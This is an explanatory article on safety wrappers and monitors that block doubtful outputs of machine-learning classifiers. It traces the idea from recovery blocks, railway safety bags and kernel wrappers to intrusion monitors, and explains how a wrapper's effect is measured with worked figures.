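# Safety wrappers and monitors for machine-learning components

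## What is a safety wrapper, and what is a fail-controlled component?

A safety wrapper, sometimes called a safety monitor, is a mechanism that checks one component of a computer system as it runs and blocks outputs that are probably wrong before the rest of the system uses them. The idea comes from fault-tolerant computing, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping a system working, or at least harmless, when one of its parts fails. Researchers now apply it to classifiers, which are trained programs that assign each input to one of several classes, such as labeling a burst of network traffic "normal" or "attack".

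Suppose a car has a camera and a classifier for traffic signs. The classifier labels most signs correctly, but now and then it labels a 30 km/h limit as an 80. Without a wrapper, the label "80" goes straight to the software that sets the car's speed. A wrapper tests the label first and withholds it if it fails, and the car then relies on its map or slows down. Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues use almost the same example in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, where the car queries GPS data or alerts the driver to take control when a sign reading is uncertain. They conclude that the classifier need not be perfectly accurate, provided that the encompassing system (the larger system that uses its output, here the car) can respond sensibly when the classifier gives no answer.

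### From fault to failure

Dependability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, usually following the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a component delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the presumed cause of an error. In *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie calls the step from fault to error "activation" and the step from error to failure "propagation". The failure then causes a fault in any system that relies on the component.

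Suppose the traffic-sign classifier was trained on almost no photographs of signs under snow. The resulting flaw in the model is a fault, which can lie dormant all summer until a snow-covered "30" sign activates it. The classifier then scores "80" above "30", which is an error, but one not yet visible from outside. When the classifier outputs "80", it has failed. For the speed controller, this failure is an external fault, and the chain starts again. The fault leads to an error, the wrong target speed, and then to a failure when the car drives past a school at 80.

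Many errors never become failures. A later value may overwrite them, or the system may never need the part of the state that holds them. Designers can also add parts whose only purpose is to stop an error from becoming a failure, which Avizienis and colleagues call protective redundancy. A safety wrapper is protective redundancy at the component's output, the last point at which the wrong label can be stopped before it affects the rest of the car.

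Avizienis and colleagues define failure against what the system is supposed to do, and the written specification can itself be faulty. This matters for machine learning because nobody has a written specification of which pixels make up a 30 km/h sign. A classifier whose code runs exactly as its programmers intended still fails when it returns the wrong class, which is called a misclassification.

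### Wrong values and missing values

A misclassification is a content failure, in which the component delivers a wrong value. A component can also fail in its timing, by delivering too early or too late, or it can deliver nothing. Avizienis and colleagues call the last case a silent failure. Much of the other literature, including the work on wrappers for classifiers, uses the term omission failure. An ISO/IEC working draft (2017) describes an omission failure as a service that a client asks for and never gets.

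Omissions are usually easier to handle than wrong labels, because the speed controller can detect a missing label and react to it. A wrong label has the same form as a right one. If the label is "80", a valid speed limit, the controller cannot detect that it belongs to another road. Redundant hardware also needs fewer units when each one either gives the right value or stays silent. Two such units are enough to survive the failure of one, because any value that arrives is right. If a unit can return wrong values, the designer needs three units and a majority vote.

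The system must still detect the missing output. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh classify omissions as detectable in synchronous systems, where execution speeds and message delays have known limits. Without such limits, a receiver can't distinguish a silent component from a slow one. Railway systems address this with fixed cycles, in each of which sensors, actuators and communication channels exchange data or "I am alive" messages. If a component sends nothing for many cycles in a row, the system treats it as broken.

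A wrapper that sends an explicit notice when it withholds a reading is better than one that stays silent. In the 2004 taxonomy, this is a signaled failure. The notice is nearly essential for traffic signs because most stretches of road have no sign. If the speed controller receives nothing both when there is no sign and when the reading of a sign is doubtful, the car may drive through a stop sign whose reading the wrapper correctly withheld.

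### Components that fail in a controlled way

A designer who can't prevent a component from failing may still be able to restrict how it fails. Avizienis and colleagues define several related terms for this.

| Term | How the component fails | What a traffic-sign reader of this kind does |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-controlled | Only in the ways that its specification lists, and only to an acceptable extent | Withholds doubtful labels, and returns wrong ones no more often than the specification allows |
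| Fail-stop (or fail-halt) | To an acceptable extent, only by halting | Freezes on its last label or goes quiet, but does not emit erratic labels |
| Fail-silent | To an acceptable extent, only by delivering nothing | Sends no label at all once it has failed |
| Fail-safe | To an acceptable extent, only with minor consequences | May even return a wrong label, as long as little harm comes of it |

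Usage varies outside that paper. In lecture notes from the University of New South Wales, a server that halts is fail-stop if its clients can tell that it has halted and fail-silent if they can't. Readers should check which meaning a manufacturer intends when a product's documentation says "fail-silent".

A classifier inside a wrapper fits "fail-controlled" better than the narrower terms. After a bad input, it skips one answer and continues with the next image instead of halting. It isn't strictly silent in failure either, because some wrong labels will get past any realistic wrapper. Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues define a fail-controlled classifier as one that can classify correctly, misclassify or omit its output. Their ideal is a classifier that omits all of its wrong answers and no correct ones. Whether a classifier counts as fail-controlled therefore depends mostly on what "to an acceptable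 extent" means, and somebody has to put a number on that for each application.

A component can be fail-silent without being fail-safe, or the reverse, because fail-silent describes the form of a failure and fail-safe describes its consequences. Where inaction is harmless, the two coincide. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) gives electrical fuses, safety valves on boilers and dead man's switches on trains as examples of devices that leave a system safe when something fails. A train that stops on the track is usually in a safe state, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* states that in aerospace a missing prediction must lead to some way of carrying on without it.

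Cars are somewhere in between. Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues think a traffic-sign reader can occasionally reject an image if it still recognises the sign correctly in time for the car to brake or steer. A rejection 80 metres before a stop sign leaves time for several more images, but at 10 metres it leaves only an emergency stop, which risks a rear-end collision. For a pedestrian detector, they still prefer an omission to a misclassification, and expect the omission to trigger emergency braking.

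Withholding an output also makes a component less useful when that output would have been correct. In the extreme case, a component that never answers is never wrong, but it is useless. Avizienis and colleagues list safety (the absence of catastrophic consequences) and availability (readiness for correct service) as an example of dependability attributes that conflict.

### What the wrapper does

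*Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) describes a safety wrapper as a complement to an existing component. The wrapper continuously checks invariants or processes additional data to detect dangerous behaviour, and it blocks erroneous outputs before they spread through the system.

An invariant is a condition that must hold whenever the component behaves acceptably. For the sign classifier, one invariant might be that the speed limit it reads is one the country's traffic law allows. A reading of 37 km/h would violate this invariant, but misreading 30 as 80 would not, so the wrapper can also use additional data to detect errors. It can compare the reading with the limit on the map, the labels for the previous few images of the same sign, or the answer of a second classifier. It can also compute an uncertainty measure,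 a number that indicates how much to doubt a particular prediction.

The checks may disagree or return intermediate values, but the wrapper must either pass the label on or block it. A simple rule is to use a threshold. For example, one of the wrappers that Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues tested blocks every prediction to which the classifier assigns a probability of 0.8 or less. Blocking a label is called a rejection. The encompassing system then receives no label, which is an omission.

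A safety wrapper must block a wrong output before it reaches the rest of the system. A mechanism that detects a wrong speed limit a second after the controller has acted on it is not a safety wrapper, though it may help an accident investigator.

Rejecting outputs adds no correct answers. If the classifier labels 95 signs in 100 correctly, the wrapped classifier will deliver at most 95 correct labels, and fewer if the wrapper rejects some of them. All the gain comes from the other five, because the wrapper turns content failures into omissions when it rejects wrong labels. The wrapper can also fail. Avizienis and colleagues describe two ways a detecting mechanism can fail. It can raise a false alarm, or it can give no signal when something has failed. For the sign reader, that means withholding a correct label or letting a wrong one through, and the standard scores for wrappers count how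 often each happens. Avizienis and colleagues also insist that fault-tolerance mechanisms need protection against their own faults.

A good wrapper on one component, such as the sign reader, does not make the whole car safe. *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?* (2024) calls a safe and reliable classification model necessary but not sufficient, because data acquisition, preprocessing, decision-making and actuation can all fail separately.

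Most of this literature uses "wrapper" and "monitor" almost interchangeably; Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli write "safety wrappers (or safety monitors)". Some monitors, however, only raise an alarm. The doubtful label still reaches the car, together with a warning, and the car's designers have to decide how far to trust the warning. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* also uses "safety wrapper" in a narrower sense, for one of five designs, which examines inputs and outputs together and, where possible, the model's internals.

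### Why a classifier always returns an answer

A developer builds a classifier from a training set, a collection of examples usually labeled with the correct class. Each example is a list of feature values, such as the brightness of every pixel. The training algorithm fits a mathematical model to these examples, and the developer then tries the model on a test set of examples not used in the fitting. The share of correct predictions on the test set is the accuracy. An accuracy of 0.95 implies a misclassification probability of 0.05, at least for inputs that resemble the test set.

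The finished model maps every possible input to some class. A typical neural network computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class $i$, and a function called softmax converts the scores into class probabilities, positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If three classes have scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, their probabilities are about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and the program returns the first class. Subtracting ten from every score doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores. A class probability is therefore relative to the other classes and doesn't directly measure whether the input resembles any of them. The sign classifier will label a pizza advertisement as a traffic sign unless its developers included a class for "none of these".

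Zoppi and his co-authors say in both papers that classifiers sometimes "bet" on a prediction they are unsure of. The word is loose, because a classifier does the same arithmetic for every image and cannot decline to answer. A wrapper can make use of a low top probability, but the top probability can also be high when the answer is worthless. Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli quote an earlier finding that neural networks that compute piecewise linear functions, a common type, almost always give high-confidence predictions far away from the training data. This happens roughly because, far enough out in one direction, each raw score rises or falls at a constant rate. The gap between the top score and the others therefore usually keeps widening, and softmax pushes the top probability towards one.

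*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* describes the same problem in terms of the decision boundary, the line in the space of inputs where the predicted class changes. A model's confidence is lowest near this boundary, which is reasonable where there are many training examples. Where there are few or none, the boundary's position may depend entirely on assumptions built into the learning algorithm, so distance from it is a poor guide to reliability. For rare combinations of features, the safe course according to the paper is always to send the case to a human.

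An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the training data. Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues made such inputs for their experiments by rotating photographs 90 degrees, adding random noise and altering the colours. On a real road, snow, stickers and a low sun can produce them. Much of machine learning assumes that training, test and later inputs all come from the same distribution, but Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues consider this true of only a small set of static, standalone systems. They add that what makes out-of-distribution inputs hard to classify also makes them detectable, if the developers can describe precisely what normal inputs look like. Such a description is hard to produce for photographs of roads.

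### Access to the model

The checks a wrapper can make depend on how much of the model it can access. A black-box wrapper uses only the model's inputs and outputs, which suits a carmaker that buys its sign reader from a supplier who won't disclose how it works. A white-box wrapper also uses the model's internals, such as the pattern of active neurons in a network or the length of the path through a decision tree. Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues expect that white-box wrappers could be very accurate and would add little delay, since they can run in parallel with the classifier. They also expect them to be expensive to design and tune, and a finely tuned one may perform poorly after even a slight change in the system's behaviour.

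A wrapper described as "black-box" may still need more than the classifier's outputs. SPROUT, the wrapper in the 2023 paper, needs only a label and class probabilities from the classifier, and the common machine-learning libraries provide both. But six of its nine uncertainty measures need training data for their set-up, and a supplier who keeps the model secret may well keep the training data secret too.

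## How were components wrapped before machine learning?

Engineers put checks around components they couldn't inspect or didn't trust long before machine learning. The best-known designs come from operating systems, railway signalling, industrial boilers and computer security. In nearly all of them, someone could specify in advance which outputs were acceptable.

### Recovery blocks and acceptance tests

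Brian Randell, a computer scientist at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne, proposed the recovery block in 1975. It combines a program with a spare of a different design and a test that determines when to use the spare. Hardware engineers already kept spare processors to replace broken ones, but an identical spare copy of a program would have the same bugs as the original. Randell's *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (reprinted in 1978) addresses errors caused by design mistakes, particularly in system software, as well as occasional hardware malfunctions.

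Randell's own example is a program that sorts a list of numbers. In slightly simplified notation:

```
ensure   the list is in order, and its sum equals the sum of the original list
by       quickersort
else by  quicksort
else by  bubblesort
else     error
```

The condition after "ensure" is the acceptance test. The three sorting programs are the alternates, and the first of them, the primary alternate, is normally the most efficient. Lecture notes by Alsarraj (2025), *Software Fault Tolerant*, call the part of the system that runs the block the "executive". The executive starts the primary alternate. Before this program first changes any variable outside the block, a mechanism called the recovery cache saves that variable's old value. When the program finishes, the executive evaluates the acceptance test. If the result passes, the executive discards the saved values and the larger program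 continues. If the result fails, the executive restores the saved values and runs the next alternate.

If every alternate fails, the whole recovery block fails. If that block is nested inside another, the enclosing block restores its own saved values and tries its next alternate. An alternate stuck in an endless loop would never reach the acceptance test, so many real-time versions add a watchdog timer to stop any alternate that runs too long.

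The acceptance test in the example is incomplete. If the original list is 3, 1, 2 and a faulty program returns 2, 2, 2, the result passes because it is in order and its sum is still 6. A complete test would check that the output contains exactly the numbers in the input, which takes more computing time. Randell accepted this compromise. An acceptance test only has to establish that the result is good enough for the program that uses it, which is a weaker standard than correctness. In another of his examples, the task is to add an item to a sequence, and one of the later alternates drops the item and prints a warning. The test passes because the sequence is still consistent.

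A recovery block can also fail because its parts share a mistake. If the programmers who wrote the acceptance test and the primary alternate misread the requirements in the same way, the test will accept the wrong result. A probabilistic analysis of recovery blocks published by NASA (1983) treats such correlated faults separately.

The safety wrapper descends directly from the acceptance test. It keeps the test but usually leaves the alternates to the larger system. Some later designs, such as the Simplex architecture and recovery blocks built from classifiers, keep both.

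### The safety bag in a railway interlocking

Randell's test checks whether a result is acceptable to the program that requested it. Railway engineers were concerned more narrowly with whether a command could cause an accident. A railway interlocking controls the points and signals of a station and prevents two trains from getting conflicting routes. Elektra, an electronic interlocking that Alcatel Austria brought into service around the end of the 1980s, splits this work between two programs (Kantz and Koza, *The ELEKTRA Railway Signalling System*, 1995).

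The main program, written in a conventional programming language, takes the operator's request for a route and works out the commands for points and signals. The second program, the "safety bag", is an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules to the current situation. Its rules come from the railway's safety regulations. The safety bag checks each command from the main program, and the command takes effect only if it passes.

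Suppose a bug makes the main program issue a command to clear a signal for a stretch of track where a train is still standing. One of the safety bag's rules forbids a clear signal unless the track ahead is free and the points along the route are locked, so the safety bag rejects the command and the signal stays red. This delays the approaching train but prevents a collision. If the main program instead sends the train to the wrong platform along a free and properly locked route, the safety bag allows the command. The international standard IEC 61508 describes the safety bag as an external monitor that ensures that the main computer's actions are safe, though not necessarily correct.

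This restriction makes the second program practical. A program that runs a station must handle timetables, operator displays and many kinds of request, but the conditions for a safe signal fit into a far shorter list. Railways had also written down these safety rules long before they had computers.

Elektra runs each of the two programs on three computers that vote, so that one broken computer can't determine the outcome. Voting doesn't protect against a bug, since three copies of the same program will make the same mistake. The safety bag guards against such bugs because it follows a different specification and uses a different style of programming. The two programs would still fail together if both used the same wrong map of the station's tracks.

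### Powell's assumption coverage

Designs like these depend on assumptions about how components fail. An engineer who duplicates a computer, for example, may assume that each copy will either send the right value or send nothing. In *Failure Mode Assumptions and Assumption Coverage* (1992), David Powell asked what happens to a system's reliability if such an assumption is only mostly true. He called the probability that the assumption holds its assumption coverage.

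Let $S$ be the event that the system behaves as required, and $X$ the event that the assumption about failures holds. Then

$$\Pr(S) = \Pr(S \mid X)\,\Pr(X) + \Pr(S \mid \text{not } X)\,\Pr(\text{not } X)$$

The designer's analysis gives only $\Pr(S \mid X)$. Nobody has analysed what the system does when the assumption is false, so a cautious engineer counts the second term as zero. $\Pr(X)$ is then an upper limit on the dependability the engineer can claim. If a proof shows that a system never fails as long as its computers fail silently, and this condition holds with probability 0.99, the proof supports a claim of at most 0.99.

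A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a computer fails during a mission with probability $p = 0.01$, that computers fail independently, and that a share $c$ of the failures are silent. With two computers, the system uses whatever value arrives and is lost if any wrong value arrives or if both computers are silent. It survives if both computers work, or if one works and the other fails silently. The probability that it fails is therefore

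$$1 - (1-p)^2 - 2p(1-p)c = p^2 + 2p(1-p)(1-c)$$

A majority vote among three computers does not rely on a failed computer going silent. The vote fails when at least two computers fail, which has probability $3p^2(1-p) + p^3$ if each fails independently with probability $p$.

| Arrangement | Share of failures that are silent | System failures per 10,000 missions |
|---|---|---|
| One computer | any | 100 |
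| Two computers | 100% | 1 |
| Two computers | 99.9% | 1.2 |
| Two computers | 99% | 3 |
| Two computers | 90% | 21 |
| Two computers | 50% | 100 |
| Three computers with a vote | any | 3 |

If one failure in ten produces a wrong value, the duplicated system fails about twenty times as often as its designer expects. If half of failures do, adding the second computer doesn't make the system more reliable.

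Powell showed that the extra redundancy needed to tolerate a wider range of failures can sometimes make a system less dependable. A weaker assumption about how components fail holds at least as often as a stronger one, and the assumption that they may do anything always holds, even if some don't fail by going silent. But weaker assumptions require more hardware, which has more ways to fail. In the table, two computers that are silent in 99.9% of their failures do better than three that vote, because the larger system has three pairs of computers that could fail together and the smaller has only one.

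The share of a wrapped component's failures that are silent depends on the wrapper. If a wrapper blocks 90 of every 100 wrong labels from a traffic-sign classifier, the assumption that the classifier fails only by omission holds for 90% of its failures. A system designed as if the assumption always held has the same problem as the two computers in the table's 90% row, and probably a worse one, because a classifier errs far more often than a computer breaks down.

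### Predicates on an operating-system kernel

During the 1990s, companies that built critical systems increasingly bought standard software instead of writing their own. Buying was cheaper, but the buyer usually couldn't change the software and often knew little about how it behaved when something went wrong. Programmers already used wrappers to adapt such products. *Protective wrapping of off-the-shelf components* (van der Meulen, Riddle and colleagues, 2005) states that most wrappers change what a component does, whereas protective wrapping aims to make it more dependable.

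A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that allocates processor time and memory and coordinates the programs running on it. Fabre, Salles and colleagues (1999), in *Assessment of COTS microkernels by fault injection*, questioned whether critical systems could be built on off-the-shelf microkernels, since people seldom knew how these behaved when faults occurred. They proposed to find out by fault injection, which means deliberately corrupting a system and recording what it does.

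Salles, Rodríguez, Fabre and Arlat built wrappers for a microkernel from a formal description of correct behaviour in *MetaKernels and Fault Containment Wrappers* (1999). The wrappers check calls to the kernel against predicates, which are conditions that are true or false of the kernel's state at a given moment.

A semaphore illustrates how this works. It is a counter that programs use to take turns with something they share, such as a printer. A program that wants the printer asks the kernel to lower the counter, and must wait if the counter is already at zero. When it has finished, it asks the kernel to raise the counter again. At any time, the following must hold:

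$$\text{count} = \text{initial value} + \text{completed raises} - \text{completed lowerings}$$

Suppose the counter started at 1, and programs lowered it five times and raised it four times. It should now be 0, with one program using the printer. If a stray electrical pulse changes the stored 0 to a 1, the kernel will give the printer to a second program as well. A wrapper that keeps its own tally can detect that the predicate is false and stop the call before the second program gets the printer.

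To evaluate such predicates, the wrapper needs internal values that a kernel does not normally expose. Salles and colleagues therefore added a layer, the "metakernel" of their title, which intercepts the calls and exposes the internal data that the predicates use. Such a wrapper would be called "white-box" in the terminology now used for classifiers.

*Dependability of COTS microkernel-based systems* (Arlat, Fabre and Rodriguez, 2002) applied MAFALDA, a fault-injection tool built by the same research group, to two commercial microkernels, Chorus and LynxOS. The tool flips bits in the kernel's code and data, and in the parameters that programs pass to the kernel. Predicates are better suited to detecting faults inside the kernel than faults in the parameters. If a program asks for semaphore 5 and a flipped bit changes the 5 to a 4, the kernel operates correctly on semaphore 4. Every predicate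 holds, so the wrapper lets the call through, even though the wrong program may now get the printer.

Predicates on a single state also leave out timing. A real-time kernel that wakes a program half a second late has failed, even if all its counters are correct. Rodríguez, Fabre and Arlat, in *Wrapping Real-time Systems from Temporal Logic Specifications*, addressed this by writing the specification in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order and timing of events. A program translates the specification into a wrapper, which a checker interprets while the kernel runs. Because the wrapper is an executable version of the specification, it catches only violations of what the specification contains.

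### Protective wrappers without a full specification

Many off-the-shelf (OTS) products lack a complete and correct specification. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2001) called the kernel work very interesting but noted in *On Systematic Design of Protectors for Employing OTS Items* that it can't be applied to such products. They wanted a method for a buyer who sees only the product's interface and has only partly reliable information from the supplier.

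Popov and colleagues propose that the buyer write their own specification, made up of "acceptable behaviour constraints" that describe what the product and the rest of the system may and may not do to each other. The buyer can draw these constraints from the supplier's documentation, bug reports, their own tests, complaints from other users, and their knowledge of what would be dangerous in this installation. The buyer can also compare what the system needs from the product with what the product provides, and should ask what harm any unrequested function could cause. Popov and colleagues regard a bug as one kind of unrequested function.

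The constraints cover situations that would make the equipment unsafe and situations that are merely "suspicious", meaning that the designer has too little evidence to believe that the system is behaving correctly. A wrapper for suspicious situations doesn't require proof that anything is wrong.

Popov and colleagues illustrate the method with a steam boiler. The bought-in product is a PID controller, a common device that adjusts a process according to how far a measurement is from its target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. Sensors report temperature and pressure to the controller, which operates a burner and valves. The wrapper sits between the controller and the rest of the boiler system, where it can check messages in both directions for warning signs.

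| Type of warning sign | Example in the boiler |
|---|---|
| A reading outside the range that the designers anticipated | Temperature or pressure beyond the expected limits |
| An input for which nobody has tested the controller | Pressure changing faster than in any test |
| An input with which the controller is known to have trouble | A temperature near the controller's stated limit, where other users report problems |
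| An output that is clearly wrong | "Burner off" when the temperature is low and falling |
| An output that the rest of the system may be unable to handle | Messages arriving more often than before |

The checks in these examples require very different amounts of knowledge. Anyone who understands boilers can see that switching off the burner is the wrong response to a cold and cooling boiler. The rule about untested inputs requires only a record of the tests. When an input is untested, the controller's answer may still be right, but there is no particular reason to trust it.

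Besides blocking an output, the wrapper can replace a message with a safe one, pass it to a simpler program, retry the interaction, or let the message through and schedule extra checks on what happens next. Popov and colleagues warn that some of these reactions are complicated enough for designers to get wrong, so designers may prefer to exclude them. They also reject the common assumption that a wrapper is simple and easy to write. A wrapper has about as many defects as other software of similar complexity.

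The 2001 paper reports no experiment, but the research project behind it later tested the idea. In *Wrapping the Future*, Anderson, Randell and Romanovsky used an industrial simulation of a coal-fired steam boiler, supplied by Honeywell, and wrapped its PID controller. They deliberately ignored the controller's internals and had no complete specification of its external behaviour.

Their wrapper looked for three types of error in the signals to and from the controller. A signal could be missing, it could break a constraint, usually by being out of range, or it could oscillate too widely or too fast. The response depended on what was at stake:

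- If a command from the controller or a configuration setting was wrong, the wrapper reset it to a normal value and alerted the operator.
- For most faulty sensor readings, it waited to see whether the problem would disappear. If not, it raised an alarm and waited again, and then shut the boiler down.
- If the error concerned steam pressure or the amount of water in the boiler's drum, it shut the boiler down at once, unless the signal was only oscillating, in which case it waited first.

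The shutdown was immediate because too little water exposes the boiler's tubes to heat stress and too much pressure can cause an explosion. Unlike a recovery block, the wrapper never tried to return the controller to an earlier state. Anderson and colleagues considered this unlikely to be possible with a bought-in component, and steam that has left the boiler can't be put back anyway.

The researchers then injected faults into the simulation. They corrupted signals by adding a constant bias or random noise, or by freezing a signal at its previous value or a random one. They also interfered with the controller's own calculations by briefly setting values to zero or overwriting its control parameters. Based on a preliminary look at the data, the paper reports that the wrapper was "very effective in reducing serious failures of the boiler system". It gives no figures to support this, such as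 the share of faults caught or the number of unnecessary shutdowns, so it shows that such a wrapper could be built in a realistic setting but little about how well it worked. Some of the injected faults look hard to catch with the three types of check. For example, a water sensor stuck at a normal reading still delivers a signal that is present, within range and steady.

### From faults to attacks

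A random fault is as likely to hit a value that the wrapper checks as one that it doesn't, but an attacker who knows about the checks will choose an unchecked value or tamper with the checker. Two papers from 2014 adapted run-time checks to deal with such attackers. Both describe monitors in the looser sense of the word, which mainly raise alarms.

*Reliability and Security Monitoring of Virtual Machines Using Hardware Architectural Invariants*, by Pham, Estrada and colleagues, is about virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical machine. Each has its own "guest" operating system, and a program called the hypervisor manages them. A security monitor inside a guest has to get its information from that guest, for example by reading the operating system's list of running programs. Intruders can install a rootkit, a tool that removes their programs from that list, so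 the monitor finds nothing unusual.

HyperTap, the system in the paper, works from the hypervisor and relies on invariants that the processor enforces. On common processors, a register holds the location of the running program's memory tables. A guest operating system can't switch from one program to another without loading a new value into that register, even if an intruder has altered its lists of running programs. The processor can be set to hand control to the hypervisor whenever this happens, so HyperTap gets a record of the programs that really run. A program that appears in this record but not in the guest's own list is probably hidden on purpose.

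The same record can also be used to detect an ordinary fault. If a virtual processor goes much longer than usual without switching between programs, the guest operating system has probably hung. HyperTap's third monitor looks for programs that have obtained administrator rights without authorisation. It checks when relevant events occur instead of every few seconds, because a quick attack can begin and end between two periodic checks. Pham and colleagues tested the monitors with injected faults and with real rootkits and exploits, and reported robust detection with little slowdown. The reliability and security monitors share the machinery that records events, and differ only in the rules they apply to the record.

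HyperTap's invariants come from processor manuals. Tiwari, Dutertre and colleagues had no equivalent source, and in *Safety Envelope for Security* they learned their invariants from data. To detect sensor spoofing, in which an attacker feeds a machine false readings, they recorded sensor data during normal operation with no attack under way. A machine-learning procedure then computed a "safety envelope", a region that contains the system's normal states. A monitor ran in step with the system and raised an alarm whenever the state left the envelope.

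A vehicle might measure its speed both by GPS and from the rotation of its wheels. A GPS reading of either 40 or 60 km/h is plausible on its own. But if the two measurements never differed by more than 2 km/h in the recorded data, a GPS speed of 60 with a wheel speed of 40 falls outside the envelope. An attacker who controls only one sensor can't easily stay inside the envelope.

The recorded data contain no attacks, because nobody has examples of future attacks. An envelope that included every possible state would fit the data perfectly and detect nothing, so the procedure has to find a tight one. If the envelope is too tight, however, it will exclude normal states that happened not to occur during recording. In the example, wheels spinning on ice could set off the alarm, while an attacker who shifts the GPS speed by only 1 km/h would escape it. Tiwari and colleagues reported that their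 method was effective in experiments, but its alarms show only that a state is unlike the recorded data, whereas a violated semaphore predicate in the earlier designs proves that something is wrong.

### What a classifier lacks

Zoppi and colleagues describe safety monitors for conventional components as a solid field that had stopped attracting much research until classifiers revived interest. They argue that building a classifier that never errs isn't a realistic alternative to monitoring, because there are so many possible inputs and classifiers behave unpredictably near their decision boundaries.

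Most of the older designs had a statement of acceptable behaviour that was independent of the component and easier to apply than the component's own task. For example, checking that a list is in order takes less work than sorting it. The railway could be checked against its rulebook, and the semaphore by arithmetic. The boiler's wrapper had no specification of the controller, but it could rely on the fact that a cold boiler needs heat. To check that a photograph shows a 30 km/h sign, however, a wrapper would have to repeat the classifier's task of recognising the sign, because no simpler rule connects the pixels to the right answer. A second classifier used for the check would also lack a specification, and might be wrong about the same photographs.

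Two ideas in the older work need no such rule. One is the learned envelope. The other, from Popov and colleagues, is to treat any input on which the component has not been tested as suspect. For their boiler, this check compares two numbers, the rate at which the pressure is changing and the fastest rate in the tests. A photograph consists of millions of numbers, and almost every new photograph differs from all those in the training set, so a wrapper for a classifier must also determine which differences matter.

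## How is the effect of a wrapper measured?

To measure how often a wrapper blocks correct predictions and lets wrong ones through, developers run it with its classifier on a labeled test set. They then count how many predictions were right, how many the wrapper delivered, and how many were both.

### Four outcomes

Zoppi and colleagues (2023) arrange the results in a table of probabilities. The classifier alone has accuracy $\alpha$ and misclassification probability $\varepsilon = 1 - \alpha$. The wrapper rejects a share $\phi$ of all predictions, made up of correct ones ($\phi_c$) and wrong ones ($\phi_m$).

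| | Correct prediction | Misclassification | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | $\alpha_w$ | $\varepsilon_w$ | $1 - \phi$ |
| Rejected | $\phi_c$ | $\phi_m$ | $\phi$ |
| Sum | $\alpha$ | $\varepsilon$ | 1 |

Every entry is a share of all inputs, including the ones that end in a rejection. Since the columns must add up,

$$\alpha_w = \alpha - \phi_c, \qquad \varepsilon_w = \varepsilon - \phi_m$$

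$\varepsilon_w$ is the residual misclassification probability, the probability that a wrong prediction still gets through. Because $\phi_c$ can't be negative, a wrapper that only blocks can't raise accuracy. In the 2025 journal version of *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Zoppi and colleagues say only that accuracy is "typically lower", "aside from corner cases". That version also covers designs the formula doesn't apply to, such as recovery blocks and voting, in which a second classifier may supply a right answer that the first one missed.

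Two ratios summarise the table:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\phi_m}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{rejection precision} = \frac{\phi_m}{\phi}$$

Coverage is the share of the classifier's errors that the wrapper rejects. Rejection precision is the share of rejected predictions that were wrong. Zoppi and colleagues call coverage the "ε drop" and rejection precision the "φm ratio" in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*.

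Papers on classifiers with a "reject option" usually define "coverage" differently, as the share of inputs that get an answer, $1 - \phi$. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) uses it this way. A wrapper that never rejects an input has 100% coverage in that sense and 0% in the sense used here.

Either ratio is easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. A wrapper that rejects every prediction has full coverage, and one that rejects only the most doubtful prediction in a million may have perfect precision. A wrapper that rejects a share $\phi$ of predictions at random rejects the same share of the errors, so its coverage is $\phi$ and its precision is $\varepsilon$. A wrapper detects errors only to the extent that it exceeds these two baselines.

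### A decision tree on network traffic

UNSW-NB15 is a public dataset of network traffic, including attacks, that researchers use to test intrusion detection. One of the classifiers that Zoppi and colleagues ran on it was a decision tree, which classifies an input by applying a series of simple tests to its features. Wrapping the tree in SPROUT lowered its accuracy from 0.852 to 0.802 and halved the misclassification probability. About 60% of the predictions that SPROUT rejected were wrong.

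These figures determine the rest of the table. Out of 1,000 inputs, the tree alone gets 852 right and 148 wrong. The wrapper rejects half of the errors, 74, and delivers the other 74. Accuracy drops by 50 inputs in 1,000, so the wrapper must also reject 50 correct predictions.

| Per 1,000 inputs | Correct | Wrong | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 802 | 74 | 876 |
| Rejected | 50 | 74 | 124 |
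| Sum | 852 | 148 | 1,000 |

As a check, 74 of 124 is 59.7%, which agrees with the reported 60%.

The system now receives 876 labels instead of 1,000, and 74 of them (8.4%) are wrong, compared with 14.8% before. Franc and colleagues call this error rate among delivered labels the selective risk. A report could truthfully state that the wrapper lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 80.2%, if rejected inputs count in the denominator, or that it raised accuracy to 91.6%, if they don't. An operator deciding whether to act on a label needs the selective risk, while an engineer who wants to know how often a wrong label will enter the network's defences needs the residual misclassification probability (7.4%).

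Halving the errors is weak evidence by itself that a wrapper works. A wrapper that rejected predictions by coin toss would also halve them, but it would block 426 correct predictions, where SPROUT blocked 50, and the error rate among delivered labels would stay at 14.8%. SPROUT rejected only 12.4% of predictions. Random rejection at that rate would have had a coverage of 12.4% and a precision of 14.8%, and SPROUT did about four times as well on both.

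Some researchers prefer a single score. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes one that adds the share of predictions that are correct and delivered to the share that are wrong and rejected. The decision tree scores 0.852 without the wrapper and $0.802 + 0.074 = 0.876$ with it. The score improves whenever more than half of the rejected predictions are wrong, because it gives a needless rejection the same weight as a wrong label that gets through, a weighting few safety engineers would accept.

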